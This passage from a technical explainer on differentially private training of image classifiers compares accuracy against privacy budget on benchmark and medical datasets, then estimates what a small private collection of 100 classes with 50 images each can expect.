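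The range of ε over which accuracy rises steeply depends on the amount of data. On CIFAR-100 with 500 images per class, accuracy has nearly levelled off by ε = 1, and raising ε from 1 to 4 adds less than three points. With 50 images per class, the same change adds 28.5 points. A hospital with a small collection therefore gains much more accuracy from a larger ε than one with a large collection, and would be more tempted to accept a weak privacy guarantee.

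### How many more images a private run needs

Another way to measure the effect of privacy is by how many times more images a private run needs to match a non-private one. Tobaben and colleagues took the non-private accuracy with 5 and 10 images per class as targets, then interpolated between their measured points to estimate how many images per class each private run needed to reach them.

For example, non-private FiLM training on CIFAR-100 reaches 79.1% accuracy with five images per class. At ε = 1, accuracy is 71.6% with 100 images per class and 84.9% with 250, so by linear interpolation, reaching 79.1% takes about 185 images per class, or 37 times as many. The same interpolation at ε = 8 gives about 31 images per class, or six times as many.

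Averaged over datasets and networks, the multiplier was about 4 to 8 at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, it was smallest when training only the head (about 20) and largest when training all weights (about 35).

These numbers agree with the earlier simple model of why noisy training works. In that model, the correct class's lead over a rival, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is proportional to the number of images per class times μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, raising ε from 1 to 8 increases μ from 0.27 to 1.67, about sixfold, and the multiplier falls by a factor of four or five.

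The model also suggests that halving the images per class while doubling ε should leave accuracy nearly unchanged. On CIFAR-100 it roughly does:

| Images per class × ε | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.6% (100 images, ε = 1) | 69.1% (50 images, ε = 2) | 66.2% (25 images, ε = 4) |
| 200 | 82.4% (100 images, ε = 2) | 82.0% (50 images, ε = 4) | 77.6% (25 images, ε = 8) |

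The settings with fewer images are slightly less accurate, partly because having fewer images lowers accuracy even without privacy, and partly because μ does not quite double when ε does. The rule does not hold below 25 images per class, but above that it is a convenient way to guess a missing entry in the table.

The multipliers describe how much more data private training needs to match a non-private model trained on five or ten images per class, and they are less reliable for other targets. On CIFAR-100, private training at ε = 1 needs 500 images per class to match non-private training on 25, or 20 times as many. With 500 images per class, it falls just short of non-private training on 50, so the multiplier for that target is above 10 but otherwise unknown.

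Tobaben and colleagues also found similar multipliers for easy and hard tasks, around 30 at ε = 1 and 6 at ε = 8. Privacy still removes most of the accuracy in the SVHN table because SVHN needs many images even without privacy. If 100 private images per class are equivalent to about three non-private ones, the SVHN model should reach about 18%, by interpolation in the last row of its table, and it reached 17.0%. CIFAR-10 loses far less because three images per class are already enough for a good non-private classifier.

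The SVHN multipliers are weak evidence because the non-private accuracies that private training has to match are so low. Non-private FiLM training reaches only 22.1% with five images per class. When all weights were trainable, the non-private ViT-B/16 did no better than guessing at that size, so the private runs matched it immediately, giving a multiplier of 1.

### Different tasks with 1,000 images

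On VTAB-1k, where every task has 1,000 training images, Tobaben and colleagues got these accuracies by training only the head of ViT-B/16:

| Task | Images per class | Transfer difficulty | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (land use) | 100 | 1.7 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Pets (breeds) | 27 | 1.1 | 38.3 | 65.6 | 76.0 | 81.1 | 90.7 |
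| Caltech101 (objects) | 10 | 0.4 | 20.8 | 39.7 | 65.6 | 79.9 | 93.3 |
| Flowers102 (species) | 10 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 93.5 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 10 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 49.9 | 77.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 2 or 3 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 24.0 | 51.0 |
| SVHN (digits) | 100 | 52.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 31.6 | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Flowers102 and CIFAR-100 each have about 100 classes, with about ten images per class. At ε = 1 both models are nearly useless, because ten images per class provide too little signal relative to the noise. At ε = 8 the flower classifier reaches 93.5% accuracy and the CIFAR-100 classifier 49.9%. The pretrained features separate flower species very well, so the signal only has to be modestly stronger than the noise. EuroSAT, which has ten classes with 100 images each, reaches 81.3% at ε = 1.

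Transfer difficulty gives good warning that a dataset will lose accuracy to privacy, but it predicts the size of the loss only roughly. With 100 images per class, FiLM and ε = 1, the loss was 8.4 points on CIFAR-10, 16.9 on EuroSAT, 20.0 on CIFAR-100 and 70.7 on SVHN. Ranking the datasets by transfer difficulty gives the same order. But these are only four datasets, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as the others. Transfer difficulty also depends on the network and the training settings, as Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge.

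The CIFAR-100 row nearly repeats an experiment in the first set, which also used ten images per class and trained the head. Its accuracies from ε = 1 to ε = 8 were 5.7%, 12.7%, 29.5% and 51.9%. Accuracies in the two experiments differ by one to four points, which suggests roughly how much a result can change with another draw of images and another round of tuning.

All VTAB-1k runs used a loose δ of 10⁻³. For Tobaben and colleagues' other CIFAR-100 runs with 1,000 images, changing δ to 10⁻⁵ raises ε from 1 to about 1.3 and from 8 to about 9.6. The accuracies in the ε = 1 column would therefore be even lower at the running example's δ.

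### Why large datasets lose only a few points

Results from 2022 and 2023 on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, are quite different from those on small datasets. De and colleagues reached 84.4% accuracy at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8. Mehta and colleagues trained only the head with their covariance method and reached 86.8% and 88.0%, against 88.9% without privacy. Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network with 947 million parameters and reached 86.8% and 88.5%, against 89.9% without privacy. In the last two studies, privacy lowered accuracy by two or three points at ε = 1 and about one at ε = 8.

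All three used backbones pretrained on JFT, whose images resemble ImageNet's. This similarity helps, but the amount of data matters more. In full-batch training, the noise added to the sum of gradients is the same for any dataset size, while the sum grows with the dataset. At each step, a class with 1,300 images adds 1,300 gradients that push the head's weights in its direction, compared with only 50 for a class with 50 images.

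ImageNet has about 26 times as many images per class as the running example. If a private run at ε = 1 needs 20 to 35 times as many images as a non-private run to reach the same accuracy, ImageNet at ε = 1 is comparable to non-private training with roughly 40 to 65 images per class. A strong pretrained network is already close to its best accuracy with that many images. On CIFAR-100, for instance, non-private FiLM training gains only about one point of accuracy when the number of images per class rises from 50 to 250.

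If the guarantee has to cover people, the relevant dataset size is the number of people. Tobaben and colleagues trained only the head on CIFAR-100 in a federated setting, with 500 users holding 100 images each, and reached 50.8% accuracy at ε = 8. Protecting single images at the same ε, again with 50,000 images in total, gave 88.5%. Without privacy, the federated head reached 84.6% and the non-federated one 88.4%, so the federated method itself explains only about four points of the gap.

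Privacy lowers accuracy less when the dataset covers more people. FLAIR contains photographs from about 50,000 users, 41,131 of whom supplied the training images. Protecting each user at ε = 2 lowered the average precision over FLAIR's labels from 70.0% to 59.0% for ViT-B/16 with a trainable head. These federated runs used small groups of users per round and simulated the noise level of larger groups, so a real deployment would need many more users per round to get the same result.

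### Newer vision transformers

More recent methods have not overtaken the 2023 results on CIFAR-100. In 2025, Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 83.6% with DeiT-Base at ε = 8, well below the 92.3% of FiLM on ViT-B/16. The FiLM result used the same 50,000 images and a δ of 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, a difference far too small to explain nine points. The gap is more likely because the ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large as the ImageNet collection used for DeiT. On CIFAR-10, Hudişteanu and colleagues' DeiT-Small reached 96.2% with privacy and 98.1% without it.

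Tuning the clipping threshold adds far less than that, at most about three points over automatic clipping in the experiments of Rehn and colleagues.

### Medical images

CIFAR and ImageNet contain everyday photographs, and private data often look different. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, 2026) tested common methods on two medical datasets. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of retinas in five grades of diabetic eye disease. CheXpert has 224,316 chest radiographs from 64,540 patients. Their two vision transformers came from CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to match pictures with captions.

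The table gives AUC in percent, where 50 is equivalent to random guessing. The first row uses fixed wavelet filters not trained on any images, and the last row is the only one in which the whole network is trained.

| Network | EyePACS, ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy | CheXpert, ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet filters, linear head | 59.8 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
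| ViT-B/16, linear head | 63.9 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| ViT-G/14, two-layer head | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Wide-ResNet, all weights | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

On CheXpert, the frozen ViT-B/16 does worse than hand-designed filters, with or without privacy. Privacy lowers its score by less than two points at ε = 1. Most of its shortfall from the best published non-private result, 93.7%, comes from freezing the network, because features learned from web images miss much of what matters in a radiograph. A small gap between a private run and its own non-private version is therefore not enough to show that the private run performs well.

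Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. Several techniques that helped De and colleagues on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on the medical datasets. Averaging over augmented copies mostly helped on CheXpert and mostly hurt on EyePACS. Larger batches also helped on CheXpert but generally not on EyePACS, probably because the number of epochs was fixed, which left EyePACS, the smaller dataset, with too few steps. Normalizing the frozen features helped more consistently. For the linear head on ViT-B/16, it raised the EyePACS score at ε = 3 from 65.4 to 69.5.

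But these scores are not the limit of what DP-SGD can do. Mokhtari and colleagues trained for 20 epochs with a default learning rate of 0.001 and searched only over the clipping threshold. Other groups have used CheXpert too, and the loss at ε = 1 varies widely:

| Study | Network and pretraining | ε = 1 | No privacy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | NFNet-F0, ImageNet-21k | 86.3 | 90.0 | 3.6 |
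| Mokhtari and colleagues | Wide-ResNet, small ImageNet pictures | 78.5 | 87.6 | 9.2 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Small, ImageNet | 67.2 | 81.8 | 14.6 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Small, chest radiographs | 78.0 | 83.5 | 5.5 |

The studies used different test images, so the losses are easier to compare than the scores. In all four rows, the whole network was trained. The networks in the first three rows were pretrained on ordinary photographs, yet their losses range from about 4 to 15 points. Berrada and colleagues used a network designed to work without batch normalization, a larger pretraining set, very large batches and a carefully tuned noise multiplier. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors on CheXpert, but together they seem to matter as much as the domain of the pretraining images does in the last two rows.

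Among the medical results, the dataset closest in size to a small private collection is VinDr-CXR, with 12,000 training radiographs. Starting from ImageNet pretraining, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got an AUROC of 59.4 at ε ≤ 1, 76.4 at ε ≤ 9 and 88.5 without privacy. Starting from a network pretrained on chest radiographs, they got 90.5, 91.2 and 94.3 for the same three settings. In the ε ≤ 1 run, this second network had reached only ε = 0.2 when its validation score peaked, probably because it started with a head already trained on the same findings.

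The privacy guarantees for CheXpert apply to single images, as is usual in these studies. The dataset has about 3.5 images per patient, so the ε for a patient would be several times larger.

### Accuracy for different groups of people

DP-SGD limits how much any one image can contribute, so patterns that occur in only a few images are the hardest to learn. Earlier studies found that private training widens the accuracy gap between large and small groups.

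Berrada and colleagues found no such widening in their radiograph classifiers. They divided the patients in MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,000 chest radiographs, by age, sex, race and combinations of these. They then subtracted each group's AUC from that of the whole population, both for private models at ε = 8 and for non-private ones, averaging 20 runs of each. The differences between private and non-private gaps clustered around zero for groups of every size, with more scatter among small groups. Results were similar on CheXpert and at smaller values of ε. They suspect that earlier work found wide gaps because its private models were inaccurate.

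Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared groups by sex and by three age bands at ε ≤ 1. The figures are averages over their five datasets, in points of AUROC. The age gap is the difference between the best and worst age bands.

| Starting weights | Loss overall | Loss in the worst group | Age gap, no privacy | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Chest radiographs, pretrained with DP-SGD | 7.3 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
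| Web images (DINOv3) | 12.5 | 15.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 17.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Random | 11.8 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

This partly supports the claim of Berrada and colleagues. For the most accurate network, privacy widened the age gap by only half a point. But the gap widened for all three of the most accurate networks, and the worst group, usually patients aged 70 or older, lost more accuracy than the average. The two least accurate networks ended with narrower gaps because they became inaccurate for every age group. A narrow gap alone therefore doesn't show that a network is fair, and the worst group's accuracy is more informative. That accuracy was 78.2 for the network pretrained on radiographs and 61.3 for the one pretrained on ImageNet.

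Every dataset in both studies had at least 12,000 training images, and most had far more. Berrada and colleagues warn that groups may need a minimum size before private models perform as well on them as non-private models do. In a collection of 5,000 images, a group that makes up 5% has 250 images spread over all the classes. If the model has to learn something specific to that group, the group may be in the same position as a class with very few images.

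### What to expect in the running example

The closest measured case is CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class, where FiLM reached 53.5% ± 4.1 accuracy at a stated ε of 1. At the running example's δ, those runs have an ε of about 1.13, so satisfying ε = 1 requires slightly more noise. FiLM gained 15.6 points between ε = 1 and ε = 2, which suggests that the extra noise would lower accuracy by two or three points. The best single estimate for a task like CIFAR-100 is therefore about 50%, compared with about 90% without privacy.

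An accuracy of 40 to 60% seems reasonable to expect. Settings tuned on a public dataset may suit the private images less well than settings tuned on those images. But 20 trials is a short search, and a better backbone or the covariance method of Mehta and colleagues might raise accuracy by more than a few points, though nobody has tested either on this exact case. If a search on the private images also had to fit within ε = 1, each run would have a budget of about ε = 0.5, and the rule of images times ε suggests an accuracy of only about 25%.

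The range changes a lot with the difficulty of the task:

| 100 classes, 50 images each, ε = 1 | Rough accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Features separate the classes very well | 80 to 90% | Flowers102 reached 85.4% with 10 images per class at ε = 4 |
| Everyday objects, as in CIFAR-100 | 40 to 60% | Direct measurement, corrected for δ |
| Images very unlike the pretraining set | Close to guessing | SVHN was at 11.4% with 50 images per class and ten classes |

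The first row is an extrapolation and the least certain. The last row assumes an ordinary ImageNet-21k backbone, and the result could be very different with a backbone pretrained on images from the same field as the target dataset.

Reaching 80% on a task like CIFAR-100 takes about 200 images per class (20,000 in total) at ε = 1, interpolating from the table, or 50 per class at ε = 4. Someone who can do neither should first check what is possible without the private images. Non-private FiLM training would reach about the same 53.5% with two or three images per class as private training does with 5,000 images in total, so 200 to 300 suitable public images might work as well.

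A model such as CLIP can also classify images using only the class names, which requires no private data and so has ε = 0. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend reporting this result as a baseline. The method did poorly on their medical datasets, with an AUC of 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7 on EyePACS, but on everyday objects it could easily beat a private model with 50% accuracy.
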